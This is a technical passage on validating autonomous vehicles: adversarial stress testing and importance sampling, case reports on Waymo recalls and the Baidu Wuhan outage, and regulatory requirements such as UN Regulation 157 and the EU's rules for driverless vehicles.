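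Adaptive stress testing looks for failures directly by training an adversary with reinforcement learning, as in the hostile-traffic experiments, but the driving system under test stays fixed. The adversary's reward also depends on how probable its disturbances are, because a crash that requires a highly unlikely sensor error isn't very useful to engineers.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The research was a collaboration between Stanford University and the truck developer Torc Robotics. In their simulated scene, a car cuts in front of the truck while the adversary adds errors to the position the truck perceives. The adversary's reward is:

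- log p(a) at each step, where p(a) is the probability density of the error a
- 0 at the end if the truck crashes
- −α − c × d at the end if it doesn't, where d is the shortest distance between the vehicles during the run and α and c are constants

The last part guides the search, since a near miss loses less reward than a wide one. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of errors. If the errors are normally distributed, each contributes minus half its square, measured in standard deviations and leaving out constants. For example, a crash might result from ten errors of one standard deviation each, or from one error of four standard deviations and nine of zero. The totals are −5 and −8, so the adversary earns more reward for the first sequence, which is about 20 times as likely.

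Ordinary simulation found no crashes in 2,000 runs, so by the rule of three the truck's crash rate in this scene could still be as high as 0.15%. With the trained adversary, the truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs. A third method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generator on random error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats. It caused nine crashes in 300 runs. Four were counted as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could, and the other five were counted as the planner's fault.

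Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the truck would crash. The adversary's errors had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method. Taken at face value, these averages make a typical failure from the diffusion method about 10^599 times as likely as one from the adversary. The adversary's search was meant to favour likely failures, but a large α makes causing a crash worthwhile almost no matter how unlikely the errors are. In trials, reducing α from 10,000 to 1,000 produced likelier errors and lowered the crash rate from 96% to 72%.

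The failures are still useful for diagnosis. Warner and colleagues grouped them into three recurring patterns and found that errors along the road mattered more than errors across it. The trained adversary also caused a crash in all 200 runs when they moved the cut-in five metres closer or further away, so the weakness wasn't limited to one exact scene.

The error model is an assumption, however. Its standard deviation along the road is one metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, or two metres at a distance of 50 metres. Warner and colleagues treat this as a specification, arguing that the truck should be at least as safe with any sensor that meets it. But a badly aligned sensor with smaller errors could make the same mistake at every step, and the planner might cope with that less well. If errors are independent, ten in a row will all point the same way only about once in 512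 times.

### Recovering the natural rate

In importance sampling, testers estimate how often failures occur by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correcting for the increase. Suppose another driver cuts in during one in 1,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in 10% of those cut-ins. The true crash rate is one in 10,000 encounters, but the testers don't know that.

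They run 1,000 simulated encounters and make the other driver cut in half the time. The car meets about 500 cut-ins and crashes in 50 of them, a raw crash rate of 5%. Each crash then receives a weight equal to the natural probability of the cut-in divided by its probability in the test:

weight = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

The estimated natural rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate. To estimate this rate to within 20%, ordinary simulation would need about 960,000 encounters, over 500 times as many as the roughly 1,800 the weighted test needs.

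The method becomes harder to use when a test changes many decisions, because the weights multiply. If each of 100 decisions has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, the weight of a whole run can range from 0.00003 to about 14,000. A few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Testers therefore want surrounding cars to drive naturally nearly all the time and to behave dangerously only when doing so could cause a crash.

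Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2023, trains those cars to recognise the right moments. Nearly everything that happens in ordinary traffic has no bearing on a crash, so a standard algorithm learns very slowly from it. Researchers call this the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, so that the algorithm learned only from those. During a test, the surrounding cars choose dangerous manoeuvres more often at critical moments, and weighting the results recovers the natural crash rate.

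They claimed to evaluate a car 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as natural driving would. They also drove a real automated car on a highway track and an urban one, while software simulated the traffic around it. The car's brakes and steering were real, but a crash with a virtual car did no damage. A speed-up of 1,000 would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 275,000 if the virtual traffic caused dangerous situations as often as real traffic does.

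Testers also have to guess which moments will be critical for a car they haven't tested yet. They usually begin with surrogate models, simple simulated drivers that stand in for the car. If the surrogates brake late and the tested car doesn't, the test concentrates on the wrong situations. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several surrogates and adjusts the mixture as results come in. It applies dense reinforcement learning to the moments where the surrogates and the tested car differ most.

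A test that misses a type of failure can give a precise but badly wrong estimate. Suppose the car in the example also crashes in 10% of cases when the driver ahead brakes suddenly, and sudden braking is as common as a cut-in. The true crash rate is then two in 10,000. If the test makes sudden braking a hundred times rarer than it really is, 1,000 runs will almost certainly not include it. The estimate will still be one in 10,000, and the results will show no sign of the error.

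Recent studies have tried to measure this problem. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) scores a generator on three things: how many of its runs end in a crash, how closely those crashes match the most common kinds of failure, and how much of the full variety of failures they cover. An adversary that causes the same crash every time would do well on the first measure and badly on the third. Measuring coverage requires a list of the true failures. The 800 million ordinary runs at the intersection provided one, but this method would not work for a planner that almost never crashes.

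*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs. The guarantee limits how far the estimated failure probability may be from the true one, at a given confidence level. This improves on formulas that hold only as the number of runs approaches infinity. But the true probability here is the failure probability in the simulator, so the guarantee doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the road.

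### Dependence on traffic and weather models

To show that a failure can happen, a simulator only has to represent something that could really occur. It doesn't matter much if the event is a hundred times too common in the simulator. Estimating how often the failure happens also requires the right probability. If ice covers one bend in 1,000 on real roads but one in 10,000 in the model, the estimated frequency of slides on ice will be ten times too low, however long the simulator runs.

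Importance sampling makes it easy to see how much such an assumption matters. Suppose a car slides on 40% of icy bends in a test where half the bends are icy. If ice covers one bend in 10,000, the natural slide rate is one in 25,000. If it covers one in 1,000, the rate is one in 2,500. Testers can calculate both rates from the same runs by changing the weights, so they could report the crash rate across an uncertainty set of weather models and identify the worst. They would still need a realistic model of how tyres behave on ice, because changing the weights can't correct a slide that the simulator calculated wrongly.

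The frequency of combined hazards is harder to estimate. Suppose roads are slippery 1% of the time and visibility is poor 1% of the time. In a model that treats these as independent, they occur together 0.01% of the time. In reality, the same storm often causes both. If roads are slippery half the time that visibility is poor, the combination occurs 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as in the model.

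Other drivers also change their behaviour in storms by slowing down, leaving larger gaps or stopping under bridges. A traffic model based on recordings from clear days would miss this. A driverless fleet that parks in bad weather can't supply the missing recordings, but human-driven cars with sensors could, since many people keep driving.

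## Case reports: floods, blocked roads and stalled robotaxis

Parking a fleet in bad weather works only if the company does it before the cars reach the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater that swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, formally notifying the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that they had a safety defect. Because Waymo owns its robotaxis, a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive.

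Recall reports and companies' own accounts, like crash statistics, describe a driving system as a whole. They show how a hazard can get past its software, maps, remote staff and operating rules, but they seldom show which of these failed.

### Slowing down for a flood

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the San Antonio incident. On a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, the car detected floodwater that might be impassable and drove on at a lower speed. Waymo describes the defect as one in which its cars, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

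Waymo had therefore foreseen the hazard of flooding, but its software misjudged it. Slowing down is the right response to a shallow puddle, since stopping for every puddle in a fast lane would risk a rear-end collision. In deep water, slowing down isn't enough, because the current can carry away even a car moving at walking pace. The car has to estimate the depth from a distance, which is hard because the water hides the road.

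On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car travelling at 40 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. Waymo doesn't say how far away the water was when the car detected it, so outsiders can't tell whether the car could have stopped in time.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. These restrictions make a car less likely to encounter deep water, but they don't improve its response if it does. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the report in early May.

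Exactly a month after the San Antonio flood, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road, this time in Atlanta, and stayed there for about an hour. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo said that roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood alert. The company uses such alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet. The April restrictions applied only to faster roads, so they may also not have covered this one, whose speed limit the press reports don't give.

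AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes how a Waymo carrying a newspaper reporter in Atlanta that day drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

### Stopping in a flood

On 18 November 2026, a storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026), Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it didn't suspend service until after 11 a.m. At least five cars got stuck on flooded streets, by Mayor Daniel Lurie's count. One stopped at a junction in the lane with the least water and blocked other traffic. At another junction, a passenger waited half an hour while Waymo's staff tried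 to free the car remotely. They eventually got it into the right-hand lane. Service resumed the next day.

In San Antonio, a car drove on when it should have stopped, while some of the San Francisco cars seem to have stopped where people could still drive. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it. This resembles a robust policy that keeps a car stationary because its uncertainty set is too wide. But the water may have disabled some of the cars, and it is unclear from press reports which ones could still drive. Reducing the fleet limited how many cars could get stuck but gave no extra protection to those still on the road.

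Waymo acted sooner for the next storm, pausing service across the Bay Area before it arrived. The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026 because of storm forecasts, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Eleven months earlier, on Christmas Day 2025, it had paused service in San Francisco in response to a flash flood warning already in force, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. On 1 December 2026, Waymo also parked its cars in Los Angeles during heavy rain, as the Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026) reported.

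### Chains, gates and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's May 2025 recall concerned simpler obstacles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had cited seven of them when it questioned Waymo, and Waymo reported the other nine.

Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the barrier or how it responded afterwards, so the cause could be in perception or planning. A perception failure is plausible for a chain across a driveway, which is thin and may reflect few laser pulses, but less plausible for a gate, which is large.

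Waymo had identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA opened its investigation, so this was another foreseen hazard that the software misjudged. Waymo released the corrected software in November 2024, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. The recall of 1,212 vehicles came more than four months later and required no further change to the cars. Waymo claims the update greatly reduced the chance of such collisions but gives no figures. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, during the rollout, and Waymo doesn't state which software version that car was running.

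Closed freeway lanes have been harder to deal with. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

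Better detection would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Suppose a slow vehicle partly blocks the open lane, and the gap between two cones is wide enough to drive through. A planner that penalises driving close to vehicles much more than entering a closed lane will steer into the gap, even if it has detected every cone. Each penalty might be sensible when the car faces only one of the hazards, but engineers also have to balance the two for scenes that contain both.

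Waymo's remedy addressed both problems. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could give more help to cars that entered a zone. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the update by 29 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the incidents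 had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrections (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

The update may have helped, since more than four months passed between the return to freeways and the Burlingame incident, compared with five weeks between the first and last incursions that led to the recall. But Waymo hasn't published how many closed lanes its cars passed correctly in either period, and the department's description of the incursions as recurring doesn't rule out others in between.

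### Two collisions with one pickup truck

Of these cases, the closest to an unforeseen hazard occurred in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and caused no injuries.

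NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. A towed vehicle normally follows the one in front, but the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned and it stayed out of line. Waymo doesn't explain what its software predicted instead. A model that predicts a vehicle will travel roughly where it points could easily have predicted that the pickup would leave the lane.

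The combination of vehicles may well be "exceptionally rare", as Waymo calls it, but that does little to make a second collision unlikely after the first, because the tow truck was still on the road and other cars nearby had the same software. Two people might have judged the pickup differently, but two copies of one system are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

Shared mistakes also make crash rates more uncertain than the usual confidence intervals suggest, because those intervals treat crashes as independent. If crashes always came in pairs with a common cause, 80 crashes would provide only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval should be about 40% wider. Pairs like the one in Phoenix are probably too rare to affect Waymo's injury figures much. But shared failures were common in the freeway incidents, where 16 incursions took place on only four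 days.

Waymo began updating the software nine days after the two collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. It recalled 444 vehicles the following month.

### The San Francisco power cut

A weakness shared across a fleet can affect far more cars when the condition that triggers it covers much of a city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out. Waymo had planned for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where each driver stops and then takes a turn, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

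Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It also reports that a sharp rise in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo had foreseen a dark signal but misjudged how many cars would need help at the same time.

Suppose 20 staff can together answer 40 requests a minute. If requests normally arrive at 20 a minute, a car seldom waits long. If a power cut raises that to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car joining then will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented, and a real queue would grow more slowly because waiting cars would stop reaching new junctions. The example shows how a precaution that delays each car by a few seconds on an ordinary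 day can stop much of a fleet when many cars need it at once.

In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had not yet disclosed how many cars had stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing in March cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) instead refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which probably overstates the number of cars because one car could stop several times.

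The authority also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve a car by hand. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a second-hand summary of a Fast Company investigation. A delayed ambulance can lead to a death, but the delay doesn't count as a robotaxi crash, so crash rates don't measure this kind of harm.

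After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog, but staff will also check fewer decisions. Waymo describes the checks as a precaution from its early deployment. It doesn't report how often staff stopped a car from making a mistake, so it is unclear whether it can safely drop some of them.

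### A fleet that stopped by itself

The power cut in San Francisco came from outside the driving system, whereas in Wuhan, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped without any reported hazard on the road. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 cars were affected and that police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation.

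The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, although one video appeared to show a resulting collision. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours and that Beijing suspended new permits a few weeks later.

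The outage shows that a fleet can fail without difficult weather or traffic, although the police statement doesn't show whether the failure began in the cars, in a data centre or in the connection between them. Training the driving policy against hostile drivers would have little effect on a fault outside that policy. The outage also shows why stopping isn't always safe. A car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road isn't in the kind of suitable place where Pek and Althoff's emergency manoeuvres end.

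### Software fixes and limits on driving

Companies responded to these failures by changing the software, limiting where and when the cars drove, or both. The table shows how quickly Waymo did each.

| Hazard | First reported event | Limit on driving | Software change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | 4 December 2022 | None reported | Complete after about two years |
| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | None reported | Complete after 32 days |
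| Power cut | 20 December 2025 | Same day | Rollout began within about a week |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | After at least nine days | Complete after 79 days |
| Flooded faster roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development in May 2026 |

A limit on where the cars drive can take effect quickly because engineers don't have to understand the fault first. Keeping cars off freeways prevents them from entering freeway construction zones, whether the fault lies in perception or in planning. In robust optimisation terms, the company shrinks the uncertainty set instead of improving the policy. This works well if the boundary is easy to recognise, as it is for freeways, which are marked on maps. It works less well for flooding, because a map can't show which streets will flood in the next twenty minutes.

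Broad limits are safer than narrow ones when the boundary is uncertain, but they stop many trips that would have been safe. Forecasters had already lowered their predictions of wind and rain in San Francisco before the 23 November pause, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, though high tides could still have flooded low-lying streets without any rain. During the Los Angeles storm, Uber offered free rides to emergency shelters while Waymo's cars were parked. Some people who would have taken a Waymo presumably travelled with a human driver instead. There are no public data on which would have been safer in the storm.

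An operator that pauses service also has to deal with cars that are already on the road. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in stages to avoid adding to the traffic. That would be harder in a flood because the route to the depot may be under water, which is a good reason to pause service before a storm arrives.

Software fixes let the service continue, but they require a correct diagnosis and can introduce new faults. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, the folding sign that tells other drivers to wait. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. The starting date suggests that the August release introduced the fault or made it worse. Old tests are therefore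 worth repeating after every update, including tests of situations that earlier versions handled well.

For floods and construction zones, the best approach is probably to start with a restriction and lift it gradually as evidence accumulates that the new software works. Waymo did roughly this on freeways, and the November incidents suggest that it lifted the restriction too early or that the fix was incomplete. A supervised trial would have to include many closed lanes of different kinds to show which explanation is right.

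### Reinforcement learning and the missing totals

None of the four recall reports on floods, barriers, freeway construction and the towed pickup mentions reinforcement learning or any other training method. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank or marked it "not reported" in all four. The company uses reinforcement learning in training, so the technique may have contributed to some of these failures, and it may also have prevented other failures.

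The misplaced priorities that Waymo described in the freeway incidents could have come from a badly balanced reward in reinforcement learning, from hand-written penalties in a planner, or from the layer that checks the planner's paths. To find the cause, investigators could reconstruct the scene in closed-loop simulation and run it with and without the part trained by reinforcement learning. In the power cut, the rule for requesting confirmation and the shortage of available staff contributed, so a better driving policy would have solved only part of the problem.

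Case reports also can't show how often a failure happens. The forms list 100% of the recalled vehicles as defective, which means only that they all had the faulty system. For the flood defect, Waymo's chronology describes one event among 3,791 vehicles. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many flooded lanes the cars met and how often they stopped correctly.

The power cut is the only case with large counts of both successes and failures. Waymo reported more than 7,000 successful crossings, and its data showed nearly 1,600 long stoppages, or about one stoppage for every four or five crossings. This ratio indicates how serious the disruption was, but it isn't the chance that a car would fail at a dark signal, because a car could stop more than once at the same junction or get stuck behind another Waymo between junctions.

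The published cases are also a biased sample, because people film robotaxis that block city junctions but pay little attention to those that turn back from flooded roads. Waymo's failures are also easier to study than Baidu's because detailed recall reports are available, so counting each company's cases is a poor way to judge which is safer.

None of these cases involves ice, which the cars have rarely encountered. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions in late November.

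## What laws and standards require

California barred Waymo from its freeways only after the company's cars had driven into closed lanes. Other governments have tried to specify in advance which hazards an automated vehicle must handle, usually only within its operational design domain, which the manufacturer chooses. Inside that domain, the vehicle must avoid crashes that are "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable", or drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. Together these limits amount to an uncertainty set, mostly described in words rather than numbers.

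### Foreseeable and preventable crashes

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), uses both terms. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists, with a human ready to take over. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. In countries that apply it, a national authority must approve a system before the manufacturer can sell it. A technical service, a testing organisation working for the authority, audits the safety documents and tests the system on tracks and public roads.

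Under the regulation, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Its list of definitions includes neither term. Roughly, a crash is foreseeable if informed engineers would expect such an event on the roads where the system drives, and preventable if a competent driver in the same position could have avoided it. Hitting a box that is visible 100 metres ahead on a dry road is both foreseeable and preventable. A crash with a tree that falls directly onto the car is foreseeable, because trees are known to fall on roads, but no driver could prevent it.

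Whether a crash was preventable can depend on how far back the assessment starts. In the earlier example of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, a crash at 50 km/h looks unpreventable if the assessment starts when the pedestrian appears, but the car could have prevented it by slowing down a few seconds earlier. Regulation 157 also requires the system to anticipate critical situations, which favours starting the assessment earlier.

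Experience changes which crashes count as foreseeable. The first Waymo car to hit the towed pickup in Phoenix met an unusual combination of vehicles, but the second car's crash was foreseeable because the first had just happened. Regulation 157 would leave little room to argue about foreseeability, because a separate clause requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another, whether or not anyone foresaw it. This clause closely resembles one of the five rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

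### The cut-in criterion

For some manoeuvres, Regulation 157 gives numbers. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if:

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 cm over the lane marking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to lose a closing speed of v, and it would cover that distance in v/12 seconds if it didn't brake. The extra 0.35 seconds leaves time for the brakes to take effect.

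Suppose the system is driving at 120 km/h when a car doing 60 km/h moves into its lane. The closing speed is 60 km/h, so the threshold is 1.74 seconds, or 29 metres. The system must avoid a crash if the other car is 35 metres ahead, but at 25 metres it only has to do what it can to minimise the risk.

The cut-in criterion applies only if the other vehicle keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, so it doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. A policy trained only on cut-ins that meet these conditions would not encounter that manoeuvre in training.

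These figures come from the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a database of vehicle rules, a supplement approved in 2025 deals mainly with lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a further proposal on approval procedures. Neither summary mentions a change to the cut-in criterion.

Braking at 6 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.6. The table compares the legal threshold with the time a car would need to avoid the crash by braking on a wet road (0.4) or on ice (0.1), assuming the same 0.35-second allowance.

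| Closing speed | Legal threshold | Distance at threshold | Needed on wet road | Needed on ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m | 1.06 s | 3.2 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14 m | 1.77 s | 6.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29 m | 2.47 s | 8.8 s |

On a wet road, the car in the example would need about 41 metres, so it couldn't avoid the crash at 35 metres by braking alone. To comply, it would already have to be driving more slowly because of the rain when another vehicle cuts in.

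### Obstacles, weather and unseen vehicles

Regulation 157 deals with obstacles by tying speed to what the sensors can detect. The system must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blockage in its lane at any speed up to its maximum operational speed, which must reflect the sensors' capability and the current conditions. Guo's speed controller followed nearly the same rule. Such a rule should make a car slow down in fog, and on ice if the system knows how slippery the road is.

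The regulation also requires the system to adapt its speed to bad weather, but gives no figures. It lists bad weather, roadworks and a load falling from a truck among the events in which the system may have to hand control back to a human driver, which a robotaxi does not have. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, which can mean stopping in its lane.

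One of the regulation's strictest assumptions is that whenever the system is about to change lanes, a vehicle is approaching from the limit of the rear sensors' range, even if the next lane looks empty. This vehicle is assumed to travel at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower, and the lane change must not make it brake harder than 3 m/s². For a car doing 100 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h, the sensors need to reach about 81 metres back. This is a worst-case calculation with a stated uncertainty set, which covers moderate speeding but not a driver doing 200 km/h.

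### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* is binding throughout the EU and covers driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs or in car parks. A 2026 amendment added technical specifications for automated parking. National approval authorities or their technical services check the manufacturer's safety documents and carry out spot checks and tests.

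A vehicle must handle "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its operational design domain. Critical scenarios include unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so a manufacturer can't dismiss a hazard merely because it is rare. Manufacturers also have to create scenarios beyond the listed ones, and they shouldn't limit the values they choose to those in existing databases. This helps guard against a weakness of conditional value at risk, which ignores anything that never occurs in the simulator.

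The vehicle must detect debris and lost cargo, and brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions with them. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle need only reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. In the parked-van example, a car doing 50 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h, a reduction of only 17 km/h. A car doing 47 km/h would just meet the requirement but would still hit the pedestrian at about 26 km/h.

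The regulation requires the vehicle to recognise rain, snow and fog, and to stop safely when it reaches the limits of its domain. Its list of conditions doesn't include ice or standing water, although the list isn't exhaustive. A draft from the European Commission (2021) mentioned a maximum depth of water that a vehicle could drive through.

A manufacturer may exclude snow from the operational design domain, but the vehicle then has to anticipate snow and stop in the safest possible place. Some hazards appear too quickly for that. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes treating every foreseeable situation that requires immediate action as inside the domain. A company then couldn't exclude sudden floods simply by declaring that its cars don't drive in them.

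The EU's cut-in thresholds are 0.71 seconds for a closing speed of 20 km/h and 1.64 seconds for 60 km/h, each 0.1 seconds shorter than in Regulation 157. They apply "independently of environmental conditions". Read literally, this would require a car on ice to avoid crashes that braking can't prevent. Its manufacturer could exclude ice from the car's operating domain or make the car drive no faster than vehicles that might cut in. The EU regulation also lets manufacturers use different assumptions if they document them and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

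If a vehicle relies on remote staff, the scenarios must include failures of that support. An assessor could therefore ask what would happen if hundreds of cars requested help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

A footnote gives an indicative overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, this is one death per 250 million miles, compared with about one per 92 million for American drivers. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets the target.

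### The new global rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two texts on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The texts have similar content but different legal effects. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is not directly binding. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that has signed the underlying agreement considers how much of the regulation to put into national law.

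The other text, Regulation No. 185, would let manufacturers get approval in one country and have others recognise it. After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating countries on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore wasn't in force in early December 2026, although AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) describes it as already adopted.

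Under the January draft of the technical regulation, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must try to reduce the severity of any unavoidable crash, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley. The manufacturer describes the weather, lighting and road conditions in which the system operates. Unlike Regulation 157, the draft sets no numerical performance limits. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that both texts depend more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after launch than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

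A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) quotes a standard definition that also requires the developer to state its assumptions. For icy bends, a company might claim that its cars either slow down enough or are kept out of service. It would support this with claims that the cars detect likely ice, that the policy drives safely at the reduced speed and that staff suspend service in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as track tests or weather records.

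A safety case exposes weak assumptions that a single crash rate would hide. If the policy was trained only on friction coefficients above 0.7, for example, the gap in the claim about icy bends would be obvious. But a safety case can look complete while omitting a hazard that nobody thought of, and the company seeking approval writes the argument. The reliability of the safety case therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the authority questions it.

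### The careful and competent driver

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the central principle of the new UN rules is that automated driving systems must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver is presumably safer than the average driver in crash statistics, and without mileage figures for careful drivers alone, authorities need another way to make the comparison.

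One way to judge whether an automated car's crash was preventable is to simulate a reference driver in the same scene. If this driver would have avoided the crash, it was preventable. A model in the guidance to Regulation 157 takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The method gives a clear answer, but it mostly tests reactions. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the model needs roughly 2.5 seconds from when the danger becomes visible to avoid a crash, while an automated car that meets the EU threshold needs about 1.6.

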